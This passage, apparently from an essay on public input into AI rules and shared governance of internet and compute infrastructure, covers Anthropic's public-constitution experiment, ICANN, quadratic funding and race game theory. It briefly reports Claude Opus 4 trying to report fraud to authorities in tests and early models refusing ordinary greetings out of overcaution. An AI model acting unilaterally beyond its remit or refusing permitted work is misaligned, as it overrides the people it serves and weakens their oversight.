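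During moderation, the organisers also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do so. But in 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to report apparent fraud to the authorities in tests that gave it access to email. A constitution needs regular revision partly because models gain abilities that raise new questions.

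About half of the public constitution's concepts also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often told the model what to do than what to avoid. To see whether this mattered, the researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
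| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The lower bias is the best result for public input, particularly as there was a comparatively large fall in bias about disability, which the public had stressed. The harmlessness ratings slightly favoured Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues call that gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post on the same experiment, reports no significant difference. The gap is small in any case. On the usual conversion, 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. (The paper's results table labels this score "harmfulness", but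 its text treats a higher score as better.)

Another test put opinion poll questions to the models and compared their answers with those of Americans. Across the political spectrum, the answers from the model with the public constitution were slightly less like Americans' than the standard model's were. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which a principle of impartiality might lead it to do. People may well want a chatbot that does not share their politics. The same model was more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

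None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles, and Anthropic now says this was probably a mistake. Hired raters, not the 1,002 participants, compared the results. The experiment shows that a developer can train a workable model on public principles, but it is much weaker evidence that the public got what it asked for.

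### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic has used one clause from the public constitution in a released model, according to Ovadya and colleagues. When it announced Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it was adding a principle, drawn from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities.

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long essay on Claude's character and values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside names, including two Catholic clergymen. Anthropic says the new constitution plays "an even more central role in training" than its predecessors and that publishing it lets people give useful feedback. But the public had no formal part in writing it. Landemore objects that the company consulted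 a few experts and the model itself, but not the tens of millions of people who use it.

Anthropic could fairly reply that voting on single sentences works much better for a list than for an essay, whose parts depend on one another. An expert reviewer may notice a contradiction that 1,000 people voting on 30 sentences each would miss. This is a good reason to change the method of consultation, for example by asking an assembly to compare whole drafts, but not to drop consultation.

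Anthropic has asked far more people what they think about AI in general. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week in December 2025. It asked set questions about their hopes and fears and followed up on the answers, which Claude then sorted into categories. The most common hope, held by 19%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. About 27% worried about unreliable answers and 22% about jobs and the economy.

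The interviewees were active users, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears, so the results probably lean towards optimism. The interviewees also had no proposals to choose between. Anthropic says it uses the interviews in building Claude, and that they reinforced existing work and suggested new research, including a study of users' wellbeing. This may improve Claude, but it gives users no control over its rules.

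Anthropic (2026) separately surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, including people who do not use AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic concluded that AI's direction "should not be set only by the companies building it". The results give the company a reason to share control, though perhaps with experts as much as with the general public.

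### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme of 2023 funded methods for collecting public input, not decisions by the public. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build a prototype. In January 2024 the company said it would form a team to build on the results. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

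A later exercise dealt more directly with the rules OpenAI uses. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models, and had compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the models should behave. It found broad agreement, changed some passages, and rejected or postponed other changes. Publishing the rejections was an improvement because outsiders could see where the company had overruled the participants, but OpenAI still decided which disagreements to act on.

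Meta has put more emphasis on discussion. Its first Community Forum, in 2022, had nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run it. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each had over 1,000 participants and covered generative AI, including what chatbots should tell users about themselves and how long companies should keep data.

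The effect of these forums on Meta's products is hard to trace. Ovadya and colleagues say the forums inform policies and product decisions. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, says it has grown into a joint effort by several companies, but does not name a product decision it changed.

Meta had once gone further. From 2009 the company, then called Facebook, let users vote on some policy changes and promised to obey the result if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included ending the votes. Because fewer than 1% of users had voted, Facebook made the changes anyway. The promise was formally binding, but the company had set a turnout threshold that a website with a billion users was unlikely ever to reach. Letting a random sample of users vote would have removed the need for mass turnout.

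### Grading the exercises

The Democracy Levels, a six-level scale by Ovadya and colleagues, distinguishes these exercises by how much authority each company transferred. Ovadya and colleagues grade Anthropic's experiment, the Community Forums and the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on disputed posts. The other grades below are based on their definitions.

| Exercise | Level | Reason |
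| --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Arguably L1, up from L0 | It informed Anthropic, which chose what to use. |
| Claude's 2026 constitution | L0 | Anthropic decided, with advice from reviewers it selected. |
| Interviews with 81,000 users | L0 | Users described their views but took no collective decision. |
| Democratic Inputs | L0 | Teams tested methods without deciding any OpenAI policy. |
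| OpenAI's work on the Model Spec | L1 | Participants' views informed changes that OpenAI selected. |
| Meta's Community Forums | L1 | They informed Meta's policies and products. |
| Oversight Board, on single posts | L4 | Its rulings bind Meta and are a regular part of moderation. |

The Oversight Board gets a high grade even though its members are mostly lawyers, former officials and other prominent figures, and Meta did not design it to represent users. Because the level alone is not enough, Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants were representative, informed and able to deliberate, whether the company can carry out the result and bind itself to it, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. Anthropic's experiment did fairly well on representation, at least of Americans, but worse on deliberation, since participants voted without talking to one another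 or questioning experts.

Anthropic could have reached L2 just by saying beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles. A binding promise to adopt the result would have raised the process to L3. Under the framework, a company can also bind itself for a limited period, such as two years, or share power over one kind of decision and keep it for others.

Some rules do not need a collective decision. A user who wants short answers can ask for them without harming anyone else. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for sharing power when a decision seriously affects other people who cannot easily opt out. Whether a model may help users with dangerous biology fits that description much better than whether it should be friendly, yet the public constitution contained a principle on friendliness.

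### Experiments and token participation

Critics call consultation without influence "participation washing". A company chooses the subject, pays for the process, interprets the answers and then presents itself as democratic without giving up any power. This could do more harm than no consultation if it persuaded lawmakers that the public was already in charge.

The usual defence is that experiments must come before authority. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies and the public both need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. This was a good argument in 2023, when nobody knew whether public principles would produce a usable model. Anthropic's early models, trained on either constitution, were so overcautious that they answered "hey" with an apology. Promising beforehand to put the result into a product would have been reckless.

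The argument has weakened since then. The experiment succeeded well enough to justify a larger one, but when Anthropic rewrote its constitution more than two years later, the public had no formal role. Nobody has yet shown that a public process can produce a long, coherent document for a frontier model, so Landemore goes slightly too far in saying that what is missing is the will to use public input, not proof that it works. But a company can find out only by trying, and Anthropic has published no comparable trial since 2023.

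A company could answer the charge by stating before each experiment what it would do if the experiment succeeded. Anthropic, for instance, might promise that if a model trained on the public's principles did no worse on agreed safety tests, those principles would govern Claude for a year unless the company published its reasons for rejecting them. That promise would be L2, and the company could still stop a dangerous result.

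*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council outside the AI companies approve three constitutions for AI models. Its members, 100 randomly selected Americans, would serve for two years after three months of briefing. AI companies, research groups and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit drafts, and a federal agency would test how models behaved under each one. When a government contract required an approved constitution, only companies that had adopted one could sell models under that contract.

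This would transfer real power, although companies could turn down the contracts and the rest of the world would have no seat on the council. Choosing between whole drafts also suits the newer, longer constitutions. But writing a good one takes expertise that AI companies have plenty of, and industry experts would help prepare the council's briefing. If all the serious drafts came from three or four companies, the council couldn't reject anything those drafts had in common. Public funding for independent drafting teams would give it a wider choice.

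## Shared control of internet and computing infrastructure

A company that adopted a public constitution for its models would still run them on chips, data centres and networks that other people control. One small part of this infrastructure already has shared global control. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit company in California, coordinates the lists that show which servers handle lookups for domains ending in .fr or .ke and which network holds which numerical addresses. The lists are needed because data would go astray if two networks used the same address. Under ICANN's system of multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, technical experts and civil society groups share the decisions.

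### The end of the US contract

Until 2016, ICANN kept the central lists under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which also had to approve changes to the top-level directory. Approval was usually routine, but the department could have given the contract to somebody else. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would hand over its oversight role. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and an ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers took over the work, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). The department called this the final step in privatising the domain name system, a policy three administrations had supported, according to CircleID's *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1* (2016). DW's *Internet address system goes non-profit* (2016) pointed out that ordinary users would notice no change.

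ICANN must still obey American courts and sanctions, even though the US government has lost its special role. Two months before the contract ended, a US appeals court decided whether Iran would keep its .ir domain. It refused to let victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran seize the domain.

### Rejecting budgets and removing directors

Without the contract, nobody outside ICANN could discipline its board, so the planners of the handover created the Empowered Community. It consists of five bodies, which speak for the regional address registries, the managers of country domains, the generic domains such as .com, governments, and individual internet users. The bylaws that ICANN (2016) adopted for the handover set these thresholds:

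| Decision | Support needed | What blocks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject a budget | 4 of the 5 bodies | 2 objections |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | 3 of the 5 | 2 objections |
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | 3 of the 5 | 2 objections |
| Remove a director chosen by one of the bodies | Three-quarters of that body | Other bodies have no vote |
| Remove the whole board except the president | 4 of the 5 | 2 objections |

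Some thresholds change when the board has acted on governments' advice. A body that does not reply counts as abstaining. If three bodies oppose a budget and the other two do not reply, the budget stands, but the same three could defeat a change to the bylaws.

A rejection takes up to ten weeks. When ICANN approved its latest budget, the Number Resource Organization (2026), which represents the regional registries, reminded their communities that any individual can petition one of the five bodies. That body must accept the petition within 21 days of the board's notice and win the support of another body within the next seven. A public discussion follows, normally within 21 days, and then all five bodies have 21 days to decide.

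These powers are binding, which would put them at L3 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. If the board ignores a valid decision, the Empowered Community can demand mediation and an independent review, and ultimately go to court. But it cannot write policy or propose its own changes to the bylaws, according to BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member*.

Policy on generic domains starts in a separate council made up of the companies that run and sell them, business users and noncommercial users. Under the expedited procedure in ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), the board must adopt a policy that a supermajority of the council supports, unless more than two-thirds of the board finds that it would harm ICANN or its community. If the board rejects a policy, it must give its reasons, and the council can reaffirm or change its proposal.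 This arrangement is close to L2 on the same scale. An AI company could use it for its model's constitution and keep its power to block a dangerous rule.

### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group's email list. Groups decide by rough consensus, which means they have answered every serious objection, even if some people remain unhappy. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion without counting votes.

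Suppose that 100 engineers support a method of identifying AI agents, and five object that attackers could forge the identities. If nobody can answer the objection, the group has no rough consensus. Requiring rough consensus also makes it harder for a company to win by packing a meeting. In a 2014 memo on how the IETF decides, the engineer Pete Resnick imagined five people supporting a proposal and a hundred newcomers opposing it without being able to say what is wrong with it. There could still be rough consensus for the proposal.

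This gives the chair a lot of discretion, though participants can appeal. The process also works much better for technical flaws than for conflicts between groups with different interests. In 2025 the IETF set up a group to standardise the signals that websites use to tell AI companies how their content may be used. Engineers can show that a signal is ambiguous, but not how much control a newspaper deserves over the training of AI models. IETF standards are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes the signal can ignore it.

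### Who takes part

Taking part in these bodies requires time, good English and often money for travel. Many of the IETF's active participants work for technology companies that pay for their time and travel. The UN's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) acknowledges that financial, technical and institutional constraints keep many developing countries from participating fully in digital policy-making.

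The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) formally represents ordinary users at ICANN, but it cannot achieve much alone. In May 2026 the board paused ICANN's regular reviews, including the review of its accountability, which last reported in May 2020. The Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) describes this as a temporary pause and reset. ALAC objected in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the next accountability review might not produce recommendations until September 2029. It also accused ICANN of putting the sale of new domain endings, which brings in revenue, ahead of the reviews.

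The petition had failed by 9 June because no other body supported it in time, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026). The Address Supporting Organization, the registries' body, wrote to the administration that it had asked its regional communities for their views and received none in favour of the petition (*ASO Announcement on ALAC rejection petition*, 2026).

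The other bodies may have disagreed. When ALAC brought a similar petition in 2025, the managers of country domains shared its concern about the delays but thought the review system needed rethinking first, BTW Media reports. Requiring a second supporter stops one faction from claiming to speak for everybody. But it also kept the only body for individual users, which says it represents more than six billion people, from forcing even a public discussion. ICANN could let one body start a discussion and keep the high thresholds for decisions.

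BTW Media notes that the five bodies approved changes to ICANN's most protected bylaws in 2023 and July 2026. They have apparently never rejected a budget or removed a director. The threat of these actions may have made the board more careful, but this is hard to verify.

### Disputes over domains and addresses

ICANN's narrow task has helped it withstand some political pressure. In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish states. The refusal was probably right, because a body that removed one country's domain would face demands to remove others. An international body that decided which AI models could be released would find it harder to stay neutral, because every decision would help some states and companies more than others.

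American officials still have influence over ICANN, as the dispute over .org showed. In 2019 the nonprofit Internet Society agreed to sell the company that runs .org, a domain popular with charities, to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general, who supervised its nonprofit status, urged it to do so. Many charities had also protested, but they had no such supervisory role.

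Shared control faces a harder test in Africa, where AFRINIC, the nonprofit registry that gives out internet addresses in 54 countries, has fought for years with Cloud Innovation, a company that holds millions of them. Organisers annulled AFRINIC's June 2025 board election after allegations that people had cast proxy votes without members' consent, according to Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role*. Cloud Innovation then asked the courts to dissolve the registry. The decision belongs to the Supreme Court of Mauritius because AFRINIC is a Mauritian company.

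In May 2026 the court let ICANN join the case. ICANN argues that addresses do not belong to AFRINIC, so the court could not distribute them to creditors or members. CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived*, an opinion piece that welcomes the move, says the dispute exposed a weakness in the whole system, since a national court can close a registry that many other countries depend on. The case returns to court in 2027, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*.

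An international AI body would face the same danger if it were an ordinary company under one country's law. Governments could reduce that danger by creating the body through a treaty that protected its property and archives from national courts. But that protection would make it harder for people to sue the body, so the treaty would need to provide an independent tribunal.

### The UN's review of internet governance

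In December 2025, UN members finished the 20-year review of the agreements behind this system. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that some governments stressed state sovereignty and others defended the multistakeholder model, but they adopted the final text by consensus. The text says that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder. It also gives a permanent mandate to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN discussion that had relied on temporary ones. But the forum cannot make binding decisions, and the next full review is not due until 2035.

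The UN General Assembly also called for efforts to tackle "concentrations of technological capacity and market power" and encouraged partnerships to widen access to compute, but neither passage requires companies to sell chips or governments to pay for them.

Internet governance is only a partial model for AI. Even rivals benefit from keeping one shared list of internet addresses, because a network that invented its own would cut itself off from everyone else. A company that trains a secret AI model doesn't cut itself off in this way. The internet's methods would suit AI best where people need a common reference, such as a register that lets a website look up who is responsible for an AI agent.

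### Four ways to share control of AI infrastructure

The owners of chips and data centres profit from excluding people. Governments and users could gain some control by owning computers, forming cooperatives, buying shares in AI companies or setting conditions on what they buy.

| Route | Who votes | On what | What the supplier keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public compute | Legislators, or member governments if several countries share a machine | The budget, who gets computing time and on what terms | The design and price of chips, and much of the software |
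| Cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | The board, fees and rules of use | The same, plus the data centre if the cooperative rents one |
| Public equity | Whoever manages the public's shares | Directors, mergers and other shareholder questions | Management keeps daily decisions, including most releases |
| Purchasing conditions | Legislators set the rules and officials negotiate | The terms of the contract | Everything outside the contract, and the right not to sell |

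Public compute gives researchers an alternative to renting from a large company. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. At typical efficiency, it could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly four months if it did nothing else. But the largest private AI machine in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, according to Pilz and colleagues. Public owners also still depend on Nvidia, which sets the price of replacement chips, and on the US government, which can control their export.

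Several states could jointly own an AI supercomputer, as they do CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, although richer members pay more. An AI laboratory run this way could give small states a real say in how its computers are used. Researchers who apply for computing time would still have no vote, so a citizens' assembly might decide what share should go to medicine, safety research or local languages.

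A cooperative belongs to the people or organisations that use it. READ-COOP, owned largely by archives, universities and libraries, runs an AI service that transcribes handwritten documents. The hundreds of electricity cooperatives owned by rural Americans are a closer model for expensive infrastructure. Turnout in their board elections is often below 10%, and a computing cooperative could face the same problem. It would also have to raise far more money than most groups of users have, and members who needed more computing time might resent equal votes.

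Ownership by users does not protect a cooperative from governments. SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, is a cooperative owned by banks. In 2018 it suspended some Iranian banks under American pressure, although the European Union, where it is based, wanted trade with Iran to continue.

A government that buys shares in a company may earn money from them without gaining control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Buying 10% of Anthropic at its $965 billion valuation would cost about $97 billion, more than most governments could spend. Even a large stake in Meta would give a government little control, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes with about 13% of the shares.

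Special voting rights may therefore be better value than ordinary shares. When a Japanese company bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI company could let a public body veto the removal of safety tests. Anthropic already separates votes from profits by giving a trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. But the trustees choose their own successors, so the public would have a say only if a government or an assembly appointed some of them.

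Purchasing conditions are the quickest route, since a government can add them to its next contract. Amsterdam's standard terms require suppliers of algorithms to explain how the algorithms work and to allow audits. A group of governments could demand independent tests, advance notice of changes and help switching suppliers. They would have more influence when companies compete for the contract than when only one model can do the job.

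The same power can weaken safeguards. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic accept any lawful use of its models. The company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Legislators who want conditions to protect the public should therefore write the important ones into law instead of leaving them to department heads.

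### Quadratic funding

Public money and computing time still have to go to particular projects. Quadratic funding lets many small donors decide how to divide a fund. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in 2018 with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. Each project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

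A hundred gifts of $1 yield (100 × 1)² = $10,000, while one gift of $100 yields 10² = $100. The donors pay their own gifts and a matching fund pays the rest. Few funds are large enough for the full amount, so organisers usually scale the payments down. Suppose three projects each raise $100 and the fund has $1,230, a tenth of what the formula requires:

| Project | Gifts | Total under the formula | Full match | Match paid |
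| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $990 |
| B | 1 of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| C | 25 of $4 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $240 |

The formula is meant to correct for free riding. People can use open software without paying for it, so they tend to give less than it is worth to them all. With a full match, an extra cent from one of project A's donors would bring the project about a dollar more. The donor would have a reason to give even if the software were worth only a hundredth of its cost to him or her. In theory, people keep giving until the last dollar spent on a project is worth exactly a dollar to all its users together. This assumes that donors know what the project is worth to them, act independently and ignore the cost of the matching fund.

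Gitcoin, a funding platform that grew out of the Ethereum community, has used quadratic funding since 2019 and says it has distributed more than $60 million, much of it to open software. This is good evidence that the method can attract donors and fund many small projects, but weaker evidence that the money went to the right ones. Donors tend to support projects they have heard of, and may overlook a dull program that thousands of other programs depend on. In an early round, a pseudonymous Twitter account that promoted Ethereum ranked first in the media category.

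The formula can be exploited through fake accounts and collusion. If project B's only donor splits the $100 among 100 fake accounts, B's full match rises from nothing to $9,900, the same as A's. The limited fund would then pay A and B about $549 each and C only $133. Proof of personhood can stop fake accounts but not collusion between real people. If ten friends each give $10 to a worthless project they own, they are due $1,000 under the formula and can share the profit.

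Buterin later suggested paying a smaller match when the same people keep supporting the same projects, and Gitcoin has used methods of this kind. These methods, like bridging methods, favour projects with support from different groups. But speakers of a small language who all fund the same translation tools may look the same as people who are cheating together.

Quadratic funding could help divide a public AI fund among open models, safety tools and datasets. People without spare money could not donate and so would have no influence, so a government might instead give every resident the same number of credits to allocate. The government would still decide how large the fund was and which projects could apply. Quadratic funding would be a poor way to decide whether to release a dangerous model, because it measures how much people want something, not how much it might harm others.

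### Digital sovereignty

Many governments want more control over the technology their countries depend on, an aim they call digital sovereignty. It usually means domestic data centres, local suppliers and laws that keep data in the country.

Supporters argue that a country without alternatives can lose essential services because of a decision made elsewhere. Britain lost access to Fable 5 in this way. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, though Microsoft said it had not suspended services to the court. The court later decided to switch to German open-source office software. Domestic control may also be more democratic, since French voters can remove a French government but not an American one.

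Critics reply that sovereignty mostly benefits states that are already strong. Researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. If ten more governments built large ones, around 150 UN members would still have none, though they would have more foreign suppliers to choose from. A country that can turn to France or India if the United States cuts it off is better placed than one with a single supplier, but it has no more say over the rules for frontier AI.

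A data centre on a country's own soil may also give it less control than it seems to. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent. French ownership would reduce that risk, but most French data centres would still need American-designed chips.

Governments can also use sovereignty against their own citizens. Russia passed a law in 2019 to let officials control the country's internet traffic centrally, and Iran has cut most of its people off from the global internet during protests. Foreign services are often the only ones left that such governments cannot censor, so replacing them would leave citizens with less control.

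African governments have good reason to worry about AFRINIC, the continent's internet address registry, because a Mauritian court could close it. Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, has drawn up a plan for a continental council that would link the internet community with "ministerial decision-making", according to CircleID's *Authority Formation and Legitimacy in Parallel Governance Tracks*. The plan would probably give governments more influence over the registry and leave its members with less. ICANN helped pay for the project but says it has not endorsed the proposal. CircleID's *Facilitation Without Responsibility*, a critical opinion piece, argues that ICANN's money and presence gave the plan legitimacy anyway.

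Sovereignty is more likely to widen control if neighbouring countries share the infrastructure and their citizens can hold its managers to account. African or Caribbean states could jointly own a data centre, give each member a vote on its use, and run open models that no foreign company could switch off. Independent courts would need the power to stop a government from reading its opponents' data. The owners would still need to buy new chips every few years, probably from Nvidia and with the US government's permission.

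## What would make states and companies obey a collective decision

Caribbean states that shared a data centre could decide what ran on it, but they could not make a company in San Francisco or a laboratory in Beijing follow a decision it disliked. Either would need a reason to comply, which could be trust that its rivals were complying too, fear of a penalty, or payment.

### The race as a stag hunt

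In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang argued that trust might be enough. They compare the race to build AI to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. The stag stands for developing AI slowly enough to make it safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country gains by racing on. Every hunter would prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that another will.

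Landemore and Tang see two such games, a race among American companies inside a race between the United States and China. They say the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules is "If we slow down, China wins", so an agreement between the two countries would also weaken the case for racing at home. They reject the common view that these races are simple prisoner's dilemmas, in which racing is each party's best choice whatever the others do. Trust can solve a stag hunt, but solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing what the parties gain or lose.

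Landemore and Tang argue that trust requires verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would supply some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

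An assembly could decide beforehand what counts as a breach, hear from the inspectors and the accused party, and announce whether that party had kept its word, though it could not inspect a data centre itself. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly treats reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately as a natural task for an assembly.

Two rivals may not need an assembly to tell them whether the other is complying. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's bases and believed what their own people saw. An assembly would add more when the evidence was ambiguous, or for countries too small to send inspectors. It would also have trouble convincing both the American and Chinese governments. If seats followed population, China would have about 17 of 100 members and the United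 States 4. American officials might reasonably suspect that the Chinese members feared their government, and Chinese officials might suspect that American companies had influenced the rest.

Citizens have judged a feared technology before, at the local level. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one species into another, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared a plague. City officials picked a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, rather than drawing members by lot. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards much like those scientists had recommended, as Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts. The board's advice had force because the city council made the safeguards law in 1977 and could enforce them against any laboratory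 in Cambridge. A global assembly would have no such council to turn its decisions into law and enforce them.

### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose that six parties could each race or hold back, and that each of them values the outcomes like this:

| | All the others hold back | At least one other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 4 |

If a party puts the chance that all the others hold back at *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 4, so it should hold back if *p* is above 40%. That is a modest requirement with one rival. With five rivals who decide independently, each must be about 83% likely to hold back, because 0.83⁵ is about 0.4. With ten, each must be about 91% likely to do so.

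Even imperfect inspections could help. If each of the five rivals had a 30% chance of cheating, there would be only a 17% chance that all five held back, and the party should race. Inspections that halved each rival's chance of cheating would raise the chance that all five held back to 44%, which is just enough for the party to hold back too.

The table may make restraint look more attractive than it is, since a government might consider falling behind much worse than gaining nothing. If it valued being the only one to hold back at −10, it would need to be 70% sure that all the others would hold back too. With five rivals, each would have to be 93% likely to do so.

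Trust is not enough if a party values a lone lead more than joint restraint. Suppose that racing while all the others hold back is worth 12 to it. Racing is then better whatever the others do, because the party gets 12 instead of 10 if they all hold back and 4 instead of 0 if they do not. Perfect verification would not help, since the party would still race if it were certain of its rivals' restraint. One such party is enough to make the arrangement fail if the other five know its preferences, because they would then race too.

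A penalty can make parties hold back again. A penalty of 3 lowers the value of racing from 12 to 9 when the others hold back and from 4 to 1 when they race, so a party should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that the others will. If the penalty is above 4, holding back is best even for a party that trusts nobody. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect. Paying each party 3 to hold back would work as well as fining it 3 for racing, but somebody would have to fund the payments.

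Which game a party is in also depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose joint restraint is worth 10, and a lone lead is worth 20 if the AI stays under control and −100 if it does not. At an 8.3% chance of losing control, the lead's expected value is also about 10. A party that thinks the risk is higher than this is in a stag hunt, while one that thinks it is lower is in a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore encourage restraint as much as inspections could.

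### Which game the parties are in

Most of what company leaders say fits a stag hunt, in which each party will cooperate if it expects the others to. Within hours of Amodei's call in September to slow the pace of AI development, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat rivals. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that he feared the pressure to do so, and that he described colleagues who shared his worries but had come to accept the race. Those colleagues seem to have stopped expecting others to cooperate.

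Companies risk little by making such statements. *Architecture Without an Architect* observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. Altman has since stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks is better evidence because a delay costs money, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a leading company.

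The evidence on governments is less encouraging. Eunews reports that President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated. On the made-up figures above, this belief would put him in a prisoner's dilemma. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years. Someone who shared that estimate would probably be in a stag hunt.

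Both governments also seem to value being ahead. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called keeping the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The political scientist Ian Bremmer says in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that neither side was willing to slow down and that Chinese officials were confident they were winning with cheaper technology.

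Amodei would limit any slowdown among companies in democracies to what America's lead over China allows, which makes sense if China can't be trusted to slow down too. He also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, partly to gain leverage for a later agreement. China's foreign ministry, responding in part to this, warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". The restrictions may give China a reason to negotiate, but they also make it harder for China to believe that the United States wants joint restraint.

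None of this settles the matter, because a refusal to slow down first is consistent with both games. The games differ in how a government would act if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped, and nobody has seen a government in that position. The companies are more likely than the governments to be in a stag hunt, but relying on trust alone would be unwise for either group.

Some businesses would also lose from a slowdown even if everyone complied. On the first trading day after Amodei's essay, European technology shares fell around 2%, and the chip-equipment maker ASML was among those that fell most. Any side payments might have to go to suppliers as well as AI companies.

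### Who could impose a penalty

Control over chip supply is probably the strongest way to enforce a collective decision, and the US government holds most of that control. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent. The most advanced chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said that few orders had come in because China is trying to build its own supply. He thought China was many years behind, but US control will weaken as China catches up.

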